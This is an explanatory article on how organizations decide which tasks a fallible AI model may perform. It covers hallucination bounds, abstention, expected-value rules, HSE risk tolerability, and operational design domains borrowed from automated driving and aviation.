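# Deciding which tasks a fallible AI model should be trusted with

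## Why limit where a model is used instead of removing its errors?

Every large language model makes some mistakes, and how much a mistake matters depends largely on the task. Suppose a hospital uses one model for two tasks. A nurse asks it to draft an email about a shift change, and the draft has Tuesday instead of Thursday. The nurse corrects the word, or a colleague writes back to ask. A doctor asks the same model for a child's dose of morphine, and the answer has the decimal point one place too far to the right. If nobody checks the figure, the child receives ten times the intended dose. Even if the model errs equally often in both tasks, the hospital could reasonably allow its use for emails and forbid it for doses.

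When the hospital makes that choice, it sorts work into task classes, which are groups of tasks similar enough in input, difficulty and consequence that a developer can admit or exclude them together. Drafting internal emails is one example, and calculating opioid doses for children is another.

Safety engineers have long built systems around parts that they cannot make perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe three strategies. Fault avoidance means building a component so that it does not go wrong. Fault tolerance means catching an error before it causes a failure. Failure management means making the remaining failures safe, for example by bringing a failed train to a halt. Conventional safety-critical software relies mainly on fault avoidance, typically with a target of less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing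 alone cannot establish a rate that low, so engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the software works. Nobody understands a machine-learning model that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the model as little as the design allows. They do not dismiss efforts to make models more reliable. A self-driving car, for example, needs some way to detect other vehicles, and a safeguard that checks its driving will usually depend on machine learning too.

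### Where the remaining errors come from

Some errors disappear when the model improves, but others are harder to remove. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, spells the word out and counts one D.

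Ambiguous input is one cause of errors. If a note reads "continue the usual dose" and the patient's record contains two doses, no amount of medical knowledge settles which one the doctor meant. Test questions can be ambiguous too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, had to revise questions that were ambiguous or wrong when it updated its test of factual knowledge in October.

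Models also make errors about facts that appear too rarely in their training text for them to learn. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of a novel's publication date. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic and use them on sums it has never seen, but it can't work out a publication date from a rule, so it has to learn the date from its training text.

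Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers tested a system on and the cases it is used for. A hospital might test a model on adults' records and then use it on a children's ward. Good results on the adults would be weak evidence of how well the model works for children.

Finally, some questions have a definite answer that no practical procedure can reliably find. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key. More training data does not help with such questions.

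### A lower bound on errors

The argument about rare facts has a mathematical form based on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often one is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala (2023) adapt the idea to programs that write text in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Roughly, the claims that a calibrated model generates with a given probability should occur about that often in natural text.

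The proof assumes an ideal case in which the training text contains no falsehoods. Some facts appear in that text many times, some once and many not at all. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next item sampled will be new as the share of items that have appeared exactly once so far. If 20 of the 100 birds that a birdwatcher has recorded belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. A calibrated model must likewise assign some probability to facts missing from its training text. It cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and far more plausible statements are false than true. Most of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

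In plain words, a calibrated model will state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at least about as often as such facts appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, in their setting:

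error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays and a billion training examples, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model with s at 20% would err at least about 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is only slightly above the bound, so the bound can't be raised much in this setting.

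The bound applies to base models, which have only been trained to predict text. That training rewards calibration because, if a model gave too much probability overall to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions. Later training on instructions and human ratings can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before this training and less well afterward. Calibration in the theorem is also narrower than honesty about confidence. A model that replies "I don't know" more often than its training text does is miscalibrated in this sense, but its statements about its own confidence may still be accurate.

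Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not prove hallucination is inevitable. They find no statistical reason for a model to err on arithmetic, or on facts that its training text repeats, such as the titles of published articles. The formula also cannot predict a product's error rate. In the experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the direction of the relationship between rare facts, miscalibration and hallucination was consistent, but its size varied considerably with the model and the data.

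### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue more broadly in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model will hallucinate on some questions, whatever its design, training data or instructions. They count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination.

The proof uses a table with a row for every model of some kind and a column for every possible question. It defines the "correct" answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the table is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question n instead differs from the outputs of models 1 through n, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

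The proof is sound, but it is little help in judging any particular job. It shows that for every model there is some set of correct answers that the model fails to match, but it gives no reason to think that shift emails or visiting hours resemble that set. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) adds that infinitely many errors can still be vanishingly rare. There are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, but hardly anyone asks one. The paper proves that developers can make the probability of an error as small as they like, given a suitable algorithm, enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. In practice, a developer can seldom show that the data are good enough, and the paper does not address the case in which use differs from training.

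Xu and colleagues make a stronger case with their list of tasks that are hard to compute. One is deciding whether some of the numbers in a long list add up to a given total. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every list. They also propose "fences", a list of critical tasks that nobody should fully automate with a language model.

### What a model gains by declining to answer

The main reply to all of these results is that they concern a model that has to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to any question that neither could handle. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

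Limiting where a model is used reduces its coverage, the share of cases that the system answers. A pharmacy assistant that answers 80 of every 100 questions and passes the other 20 to a pharmacist has a coverage of 80%. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that in some domains this loss is unavoidable. For example, no program can answer "yes" to every statement that a standard formal theory of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every statement that the theory can refute, even if the program may decline all other questions. A program that is never wrong must therefore leave some of these provable or refutable statements unanswered. This limit does not apply to the narrower domain of arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can answer every question correctly. However, the algorithm's running time can grow so fast that Xu and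 colleagues count the task among those that current models cannot do reliably.

Test results show the same trade-off between avoiding errors and answering more questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave descriptions that matched the facts for 38.8% of the questions. Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and Llama on 30.0%, because Llama declined far more often. Llama still answered many questions it should have declined, and about 44% of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Abstention is most useful when a model declines the questions it would have got wrong, but common scoring rules do little to train models to do this because they give no credit for "I don't know".

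### How error rates moved in 2026

Errors can become much rarer even if nobody can remove them entirely. AA-Omniscience, a factual test from Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalise refusals. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top score later rose to 33, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and then to 44, with GPT-6 Astra. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses the revised questions of autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. The revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so 54 is not directly comparable with the earlier scores and probably understates the gain.

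The table breaks down three results. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The wrong and declined shares are calculated from the published scores and are approximate.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
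| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 54% | 41% | 5% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Progress on this measure comes partly from knowledge and partly from restraint, and a model can improve in one without improving in the other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A hospital that had approved a task because of the older model's caution would need to test the newer one before upgrading.

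### Three decisions

Limiting a model's use involves three decisions that people often treat as one: which kinds of task to approve before launch, which cases to answer at run time, and which actions the system may take.

An organization decides which tasks to admit before it launches a model. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model without a defined range of use, because it has too many possible applications. Khlaaf proposes setting that range with an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. The hospital in the opening example might admit shift emails and questions about visiting hours, and exclude any task involving doses.

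Even within a class of tasks the model is allowed to handle, the system must decide which individual cases to pass on. If a visitor asks about a ward whose hours changed that morning, for example, the system should pass the question to the front desk. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to choose, before attempting a problem, between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. Without this training, models tended to overestimate their competence. With it, one model with four billion parameters chose correctly for 87.8% of mathematics problems, which makes it a useful filter but still leaves about one problem in eight misjudged.

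Limits on actions restrict what the system can do with its output. The hospital could let the model draft an email but give it no way to send it, or let it read a patient's record but not change it.

A safeguard at one level does not make up for a mistake at another. If the hospital lets the model calculate doses, having the model decline low-confidence cases will not stop a wrong dose that it gives with high confidence. Denying the model access to the prescribing system will not help either if a hurried doctor copies the dose into the system by hand.

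## What makes an error rate tolerable?

*ALARP "at a glance"*, from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, defines risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and adds that the idea makes no sense without both. An error rate measures only how often a model is wrong. Before trusting a model with a type of task, an organization also needs to know how much harm a wrong result would do, how often somebody would notice it in time, and what would happen if the model did not do the work.

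### A rule for admitting a task class

These quantities fit into a formula for expected value, the average gain or loss per task over many tasks:

expected value = (1 − p)V − p[dR + (1 − d)L] − c

Here p is the error rate, V is the value of a right result, and d is the probability that a check catches an error before it takes effect. R is the cost of repairing a caught error, L is the loss from an uncaught one, and c is the cost of checking a result. The organization pays c for every result because it doesn't know in advance which ones are wrong. It should give the model this class of tasks if the expected value is higher than that of the best alternative, such as giving the work to a person or leaving it undone.

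Suppose a hospital considers two uses for the same model. In the first, the model drafts referral letters and a clerk reads each one before sending it. In the second, the model closes referrals it classifies as duplicates, and the clerk only skims a daily log. The figures below are invented.

| | Drafting letters | Closing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Value of a right result (V) | $10 | $10 |
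| Cost of repairing a caught error (R) | $5 | $5 |
| Cost of checking (c) | $1 | $1 |
| Chance of catching an error (d) | 90% | 20% |
| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | $500 | $5,000 |
| **Expected value per task** | **about +$7.7** | **about −$71** |

A bad letter sends a patient to the wrong clinic, while a wrongly closed referral drops a patient from the waiting list and delays treatment. The sum for the letters is 9.80 − 0.02 × (4.50 + 50) − 1 = 7.71. For the closures, it is 9.80 − 0.02 × (1 + 4,000) − 1 = −71.22, because the potential loss of $4,000 outweighs everything else.

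The formula also gives the highest error rate at which a task is still worth doing, if the alternative is worth nothing:

highest tolerable p = (V − c) / (V + dR + (1 − d)L)

This comes to about 14% for the letters and 0.22% for the closures. The hospital could therefore accept a much worse model for letters, but for closures it would need one that makes about a ninth as many errors. Closures would also break even at an error rate of 2% if the clerk caught about 91% of the errors and checking still cost only $1.

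*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses a similar calculation to compare models. It assigns each query a cost for computing, delay, errors and refusals to answer. Putting a price on refusals also lets a developer work out how confident a model should be before it answers.

Organizations need records to estimate the terms in the formula. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, recommends that teams set aside time for checking and record error rates, review time and how often reviewers accept a wrong result. These measures correspond to p, c and 1 − d, respectively.

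### What matters besides accuracy

Reversibility is how far someone can undo an action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting a database. The draft and the sent email may be equally accurate, but a person can throw away a bad draft.

A developer can sometimes make a task class tolerable by making its actions easier to undo, without improving the model. The hospital could hide closed referrals for a month instead of deleting them, and restore a patient's original place in the queue if someone complains. If that reduced the average loss from $5,000 to $400, each closure would gain about $2.40 on average instead of losing $71.

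A high error rate may be tolerable if errors are obvious, but even a much lower one may be dangerous if wrong answers look exactly like right ones. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof step by step. Open-ended research has no such test, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving it to someone highly trusted or accepting laborious oversight. Organizations should measure how many errors their reviewers catch, since it may be fewer than managers assume.

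An error is easier to tolerate when its harm is delayed, because anyone checking for errors has a chance to find it first. A wrong date on a form that the hospital will use in six months leaves more time for correction than a wrong dose of an injected drug. But if harm begins at once and nobody notices, it accumulates. An error in a repeat prescription can affect the patient every day until somebody reviews it.

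The same error can do more harm when it reaches more people. A wrong sentence in a letter affects one patient, but in a leaflet it may affect 10,000 before the hospital can withdraw it.

### Where an average can mislead

The average loss per uncaught error can hide a rare catastrophe. An average of $500 might mean that every uncaught error costs $500, or that one in 10,000 costs $5 million and the rest cost nothing. The formula gives the same answer in both cases. In the second case, if the hospital tried the model on 10,000 letters, it would expect about 20 uncaught errors, with only a 0.2% chance that any of them cost $5 million, so the trial would almost certainly show no losses. An organization that could not survive such a loss should limit the worst outcome it will accept as well as the average.

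Copies of a model also tend to repeat the same mistake. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design or another relevant factor. If 100 hospitals use a model that misreads a common abbreviation, they will all mishandle the same kind of referral, whereas their clerks would make different mistakes on different days. Shared mistakes don't necessarily change the average loss per task, but they raise it if losses grow faster than the number of errors. For example, a specialist clinic might cope with ten late patients but not with a thousand.

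Shared mistakes make a second model less useful as a check. If two models each erred on 2% of cases independently, both would be wrong on only one case in 2,500. But *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) notes that small and large models tend to err on the same questions. One advantage of a repeated mistake is that a single correction can fix it everywhere.

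Another objection is that the people who bear the harm may not share the benefit. Suppose a wrongly closed referral costs the hospital only $100 in paperwork, while the patient bears the other $4,900. If the hospital counts only its own costs, each closure appears to be worth about $7.20, but including the patient's loss lowers that to −$71. Even if the total were positive, it might still be unfair to save the hospital money by putting patients at risk.

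Finally, L may be unknown. The hospital can then calculate how large L would have to be to make the task a bad idea. With the other figures unchanged, that threshold is about $4,350 for letters and $550 for closures. Judging whether a loss exceeds a given amount is often easier than estimating it exactly. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* suggests pricing an error at the smallest payment that would leave the organization indifferent to suffering it. This works best when the organization bears the whole loss, because a patient who bears part of it might name a very different price.

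### Tolerability of risk

Safety regulators faced these problems long before language models existed. After Sir Frank Layfield led an inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published the first version of its "tolerability of risk" framework in February 1988. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the framework to other industries.

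The framework sorts risks into three regions. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that HSE does not usually ask for further action. Tolerable risks fall in between. People put up with them to get the benefits, but only if those responsible assess the risks properly, reduce them as far as reasonably practicable and review them periodically.

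For deaths, HSE gives these approximate boundaries:

| Risk | Boundary |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for a worker | Above 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Unacceptable for a member of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Broadly acceptable for either | Below 1 in 1 million per year |
| Intolerable for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site | Above 1 in 5,000 per year |

The individual limits cover a person's risk over a year, so a developer has to convert them before applying them to single tasks. Suppose a patient's care involves 20 results from a model each year, and one result in 500 contains an uncaught error, as with the referral letters. The patient would then face an average of 0.04 uncaught errors a year. To keep the risk of death below 1 in 10,000, fewer than one in 400 of those errors could be fatal. For the risk to be broadly acceptable, fewer than one in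 40,000 could be. This calculation illustrates a method, not a standard for AI, because HSE developed the limits for industrial hazards and describes them as guidelines.

In practice, these limits rarely decide a case. HSE reports that the annual risk of death for British workers in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was about 1 in 13,000 in 1999/2000, well below the limit. Public concern often matters more. The government introduced licensing for adventure activities after four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, although such deaths had been rare.

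A low average risk can also hide a higher risk for some people. The average risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but it was higher for tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks. Similarly, a model that is safe for most patients might be dangerous for those whose records are in an unusual format.

British law requires organizations to reduce even risks within the tolerable limit to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide to major chemical hazards, expresses this duty as two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" An operator must adopt a reasonable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guide mentions a possible threshold of up to ten times the benefit for the greatest tolerable risks, and a lower ratio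 for smaller ones.

Requiring a check unless its cost exceeds a set multiple of its benefit can be stricter than the expected-value rule. Suppose a second clerk could raise the share of bad letters caught from 90% to 95%, at a cost of $1 per letter. The extra check would prevent only about 50 cents of loss per letter, so it would fail the expected-value rule. If the losses were injuries and the threshold were three times the benefit, the hospital would have to adopt the check, because its cost is only about twice its benefit.

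Lawyers and regulators dispute how far to favor safety. According to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a court criticized the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended replacing it with a broader test of proportionality. In March 2026, the UK government promised to clarify proportionality in law and to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. It did not revisit HSE's numerical boundaries for other sectors.

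### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

HSE's framework concerns how much harm is tolerable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, focuses on whether people can correct a system before serious harm occurs. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions has little effect, so only average behavior over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system.

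In a low-stakes setting, developers can learn from errors as they occur. If a hospital uses a model to draft letters and starts receiving a new type of referral, the model may draft poor letters for a while, but developers can retrain it before the losses become large. In a high-stakes setting, one decision might cause damage that retraining can't undo. Good average performance is then not enough, and developers have to anticipate dangerous cases.

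Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can matter, k the number of decisions made after an error before retraining can account for it, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within a fixed multiple of ρk√T. The bound on the average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, so it halves when the number of decisions quadruples.

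The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. The standard proof also assumes that the training problem is convex, which roughly means that training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, though Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly.

The delay k helps explain why an apparently harmless task can become high-stakes as its use grows. Suppose a model sorts 100,000 messages a day, each mistake costs up to $5, and developers need a week to correct a fault. The model makes 700,000 decisions in that week, so its mistakes could cost up to $3.5 million. If the company can detect the fault and switch the model off within an hour, the potential loss falls to about $21,000.

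Small decisions can also add up to great harm if people do not understand what is going wrong. Christiano describes a world where safeguards prevent any system from making a large change quickly, but conditions still deteriorate through thousands of changes that nobody understands. The hospital would face a modest version of this problem if patients never learned that the model had closed their referrals. Without complaints or checks, the hospital would have no way of knowing that the model needed correcting.

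### Which alternative should the model beat?

The expected-value rule compares the model with the best alternative, so its result can depend on which alternatives are available. Suppose a hospital needs translations of discharge instructions. An interpreter, available only during the day, charges $5 per document and errs on 0.5% of them. The model errs on 2%. Someone catches 20% of errors from either source, and each uncaught error costs $500. With the other figures as before, the interpreter's work is worth about $1.9 per document and the model's about $0.8. The hospital should use the interpreter by day and the model at night. An absolute limit of 1% errors would exclude the model even at night.

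One argument for judging a model against people is that people make mistakes too, so refusing a model that causes less harm than the person now doing the job would leave patients worse off. The comparison must be with whoever would actually do the work, whether a specialist or a tired trainee. It should include losses and costs as well as error rates, because a model may make fewer but more dangerous mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues add that monitoring a model on high-consequence tasks can be so expensive that using a person is cheaper.

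Comparing the model with no service makes sense when no one else is available to do the work. But even a weak service can look good compared with none. If the hospital uses the model at night, it may stop trying to hire a night interpreter, and a temporary gap may become permanent. The hospital should therefore repeat the comparison when better options become available.

An absolute standard protects people who might be left at high risk by a standard based on averages. HSE says this approach starts from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. It also warns that such standards can rely on unrealistic worst cases and impose disproportionate costs. Ruling out a useful activity can also cause deaths. Electricity, for example, kills some people every year, but it saves many more by powering homes, lifts and life-support machines.

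The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argues that British nuclear regulation has neglected the benefits lost when safety limits are too strict. One target for public radiation exposure is 0.02 millisieverts a year, while the average person in Britain receives about 2.7, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. One reactor at the Hinkley Point C power station could prevent up to 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by reducing the need to burn gas. The Review accepts that regulators cannot weigh such benefits in individual decisions, but recommends that the government consider them when it sets the limits.

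The loss from excluding an AI task is also easy to overlook, because nobody files an incident report about work that wasn't done. If the hospital refuses to let the model draft 50,000 referral letters a year, and the letters would go undrafted without it, the hospital gives up about $385,000 in expected value.

One way to combine these approaches, suggested by HSE's framework, is to set an upper limit on risk and then compare the costs and benefits of the options that meet it. The limit should apply to the task, whether a person or a model performs it. Suppose nurses make a certain mistake in 3% of cases, the model makes it in 2%, and the hospital's limit is 1%. Banning only the model would leave patients with the worse option. The hospital should instead change the procedure, perhaps by adding a check, until either the nurses or the model can meet the limit.

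## How is an operating domain written down?

Before a hospital can limit a model to certain conditions, it has to write those conditions down in an operational design domain (ODD). For example, if the hospital has tested the model only on typed letters in English, its ODD might exclude handwritten letters and letters in Polish. Most methods for writing an ODD come from automated driving.

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) is in J3016, a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The 2021 edition, quoted in Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system or one of its features is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and whether particular traffic or road features are present.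 For example, a lane-keeping feature might have an ODD of motorways in daylight without snow.

### Dividing a domain into attributes

Britain's national standards body, BSI, published a scheme for describing these conditions in August 2020. BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020) informed an international standard, ISO 34503, and BSI withdrew the original in March 2025. Its successor, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to using the international standard. In ISO 34503, ISO (2023), the International Organization for Standardization, sorts conditions into three groups:

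| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in place | Lanes, road surface, signs, junctions, roundabouts |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, other atmospheric conditions and connectivity | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Other road users and the vehicle itself |

Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery because they stay at one location, even though they change. An ODD can include an attribute, exclude it or allow it only under some condition. A developer might include roundabouts, exclude snow and allow rain only at low speed. The standard calls for objective boundaries, so a limit in millimetres of rain per hour is better than "light rain". Rain also varies by place and by hour. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, which sets out the scope of the new guide, says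 the guide will include detailed examples of how to describe this variation.

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions in the place where people will use the vehicle. Suppose a city has snow in January and a manufacturer's ODD excludes snow. By comparing the two, the city can see that it needs another form of transport in January or a vehicle with a wider ODD. A hospital could likewise compare the letters a model can handle with the letters the hospital receives.

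### Leaving the domain

ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet, so the vehicle needs a way to respond when conditions move outside the ODD. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) calls this response the fallback. Either a person or a system continues driving, or the vehicle reaches a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping at the side of the road.

The level of automation determines who performs the fallback. At Level 3, the system drives but may ask a person, who must be ready, to take over. At Level 4, the system can reach a minimal risk condition without help. A Level 5 system has an unlimited ODD, so it cannot leave it. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system that drives well within its ODD may be unable to handle leaving it.

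Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle is safe within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Developers who cannot show this may have to narrow the conditions. ISO also recommends testing outside the defined conditions, to check that people cannot misuse the system there.

A chatbot can often stop easily by declining a question and referring the user to someone else, but stopping is harder for a system that takes actions. A model that stops halfway through moving 500 patient records may leave them in a worse state than before, so its exit procedure should include steps for finishing or undoing the move.

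Regulators have moved faster on safety requirements than on a common format for ODDs. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). But the Informal Working Group on Automated Driving Systems' *ADS IWG* lists a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the items the original rules did not address.

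### Aircraft, trains and welds

Aviation already had a similar idea in the flight envelope, the combinations of speed and altitude at which an aircraft must work. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues show how engineers can divide an envelope among an aircraft's parts. In their example, a component used during takeoff must work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, at speeds up to Mach 0.4. The component contains a machine-learning model and the software around it. Because there is too little data on takeoffs below sea level, the engineers restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level, and the other software has to handle the lower altitudes.

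A product can therefore have a wider domain than the model inside it. A hospital's referral system could accept handwritten letters that its model cannot read, as long as other software recognizes them and sends them to a clerk.

Kaakai and colleagues also include the system's health, such as whether a sensor has failed, among the conditions. They warn that a data error can make an invalid case look valid. If software records an altitude of 20,000 feet as 2,000, the wrong figure falls inside the permitted range, so a range check will accept it. A range check could also accept a child's weight entered as 20 kilograms when the nurse meant 20 pounds.

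In rail, the German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025) adapts SAE's definition to AI systems. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) argues that every AI application would benefit from an ODD. Its example comes from Confiance.ai, a French research programme, where a model looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts set limits on the brightness of the image and allowed the piece to be rotated by up to 30° in either direction and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. Software can measure all of these and reject a photograph outside the limits before it reaches the model. The drawback is that if the photographs change and developers retrain the model, they may also have to revise the ODD, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe as slow and costly.

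### Extending the idea to general AI systems

Khlaaf proposes five categories for the ODD of a general AI system: the application, the people and agents involved, the routes by which data enter and results leave, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at risk. For its letters, the hospital would use these categories to ask who reads each draft, whether the model sees scanned documents, whether it serves patients with limited English less well, and what private data it could expose. Khlaaf calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because the same fault can do different harm in different settings.

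Khlaaf argues against certifying a "generic" system by comparison with aviation. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for every purpose. She sees no reason to demand such a procedure for AI before assessing particular uses.

The argument is compatible with some testing of the model on its own. Aviation authorities certify engines separately from aircraft, although only within stated operating limits. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the EU's law similarly regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A developer doesn't need to know every future use of a model to test whether it would help someone make a weapon, but a hospital couldn't tell from the result whether to trust the model with morphine doses.

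Khlaaf's categories are better for finding hazards than for setting limits. The "language" category helps the hospital remember to consider letters written in Polish, but the hospital still has to decide whether to include them in the operating domain.

### Deriving a domain from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development. This becomes difficult when conditions interact. A safe landing speed depends on the weather, so separate limits on speed and wind may permit a dangerous combination of the two. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead derive the domain from records of operation:

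1. Describe each recorded situation with numbers, such as speed and wind, and rescale them to comparable ranges. Separate the situations that belong in the domain from any that are known to lie outside it.
2. Center a bell-shaped function on each inside record. It equals 1 at the record and falls toward 0 with distance. The spacing of nearby records determines its width.
3. Combine the functions into one score between 0 and 1.
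4. If a known outside record scores too high, shrink the function that contributes most to its score. Repeat until every outside record scores below a set maximum.
5. Use inside records held back from the earlier steps to choose a threshold that should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of valid situations. A new situation is inside the domain if its score reaches the threshold.

With one variable, the function for record i and the combined score are:

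aᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2wᵢ²)

score(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

Here xᵢ is the recorded value, wᵢ is the width of its function and N is the number of records. Suppose two flights took place in winds of 10 and 14 knots, and both functions have a width of 2. A wind of 12 knots gets 0.61 from each function and a combined score of about 0.85. A wind of 20 knots scores about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the domain includes 12 knots and excludes 20.

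The method can follow irregular shapes, whereas a simple convex boundary around the records might enclose dangerous gaps between them. Christensen and colleagues validated it on synthetic data and an aviation case. Someone still has to decide which situations belong inside, and a variable that nobody recorded cannot affect the boundary. Rare but safe conditions may also fall outside, which reduces coverage.

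The method requires numerical conditions, so it is hard to apply to written questions. A developer could use a model to turn each question into a list of numbers, but two questions with similar numbers may differ greatly in difficulty. For example, "Which leave is paid?" and "Which leave is paid if I resign?" share most of their words, but the answer to the second may depend on several clauses.

### Adding probabilities to a domain

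Even a perfect boundary does not show how often each condition inside it occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates why this matters with a system that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy would be 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if those numbers were reversed. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so accuracy on a representative sample there would be 90.7%.

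Wiesbrock's method first divides the domain into classes so that every situation belongs to exactly one. For an automatic train, a class might combine a type of track, a range of curvature and a signal at a certain distance. The developer then estimates how often each property occurs and describes how the properties depend on one another. For instance, high-speed lines have few tight curves. An algorithm turns these estimates into a probability for every class. The developer draws test cases at random according to these probabilities and can also use them to reweight old test results.

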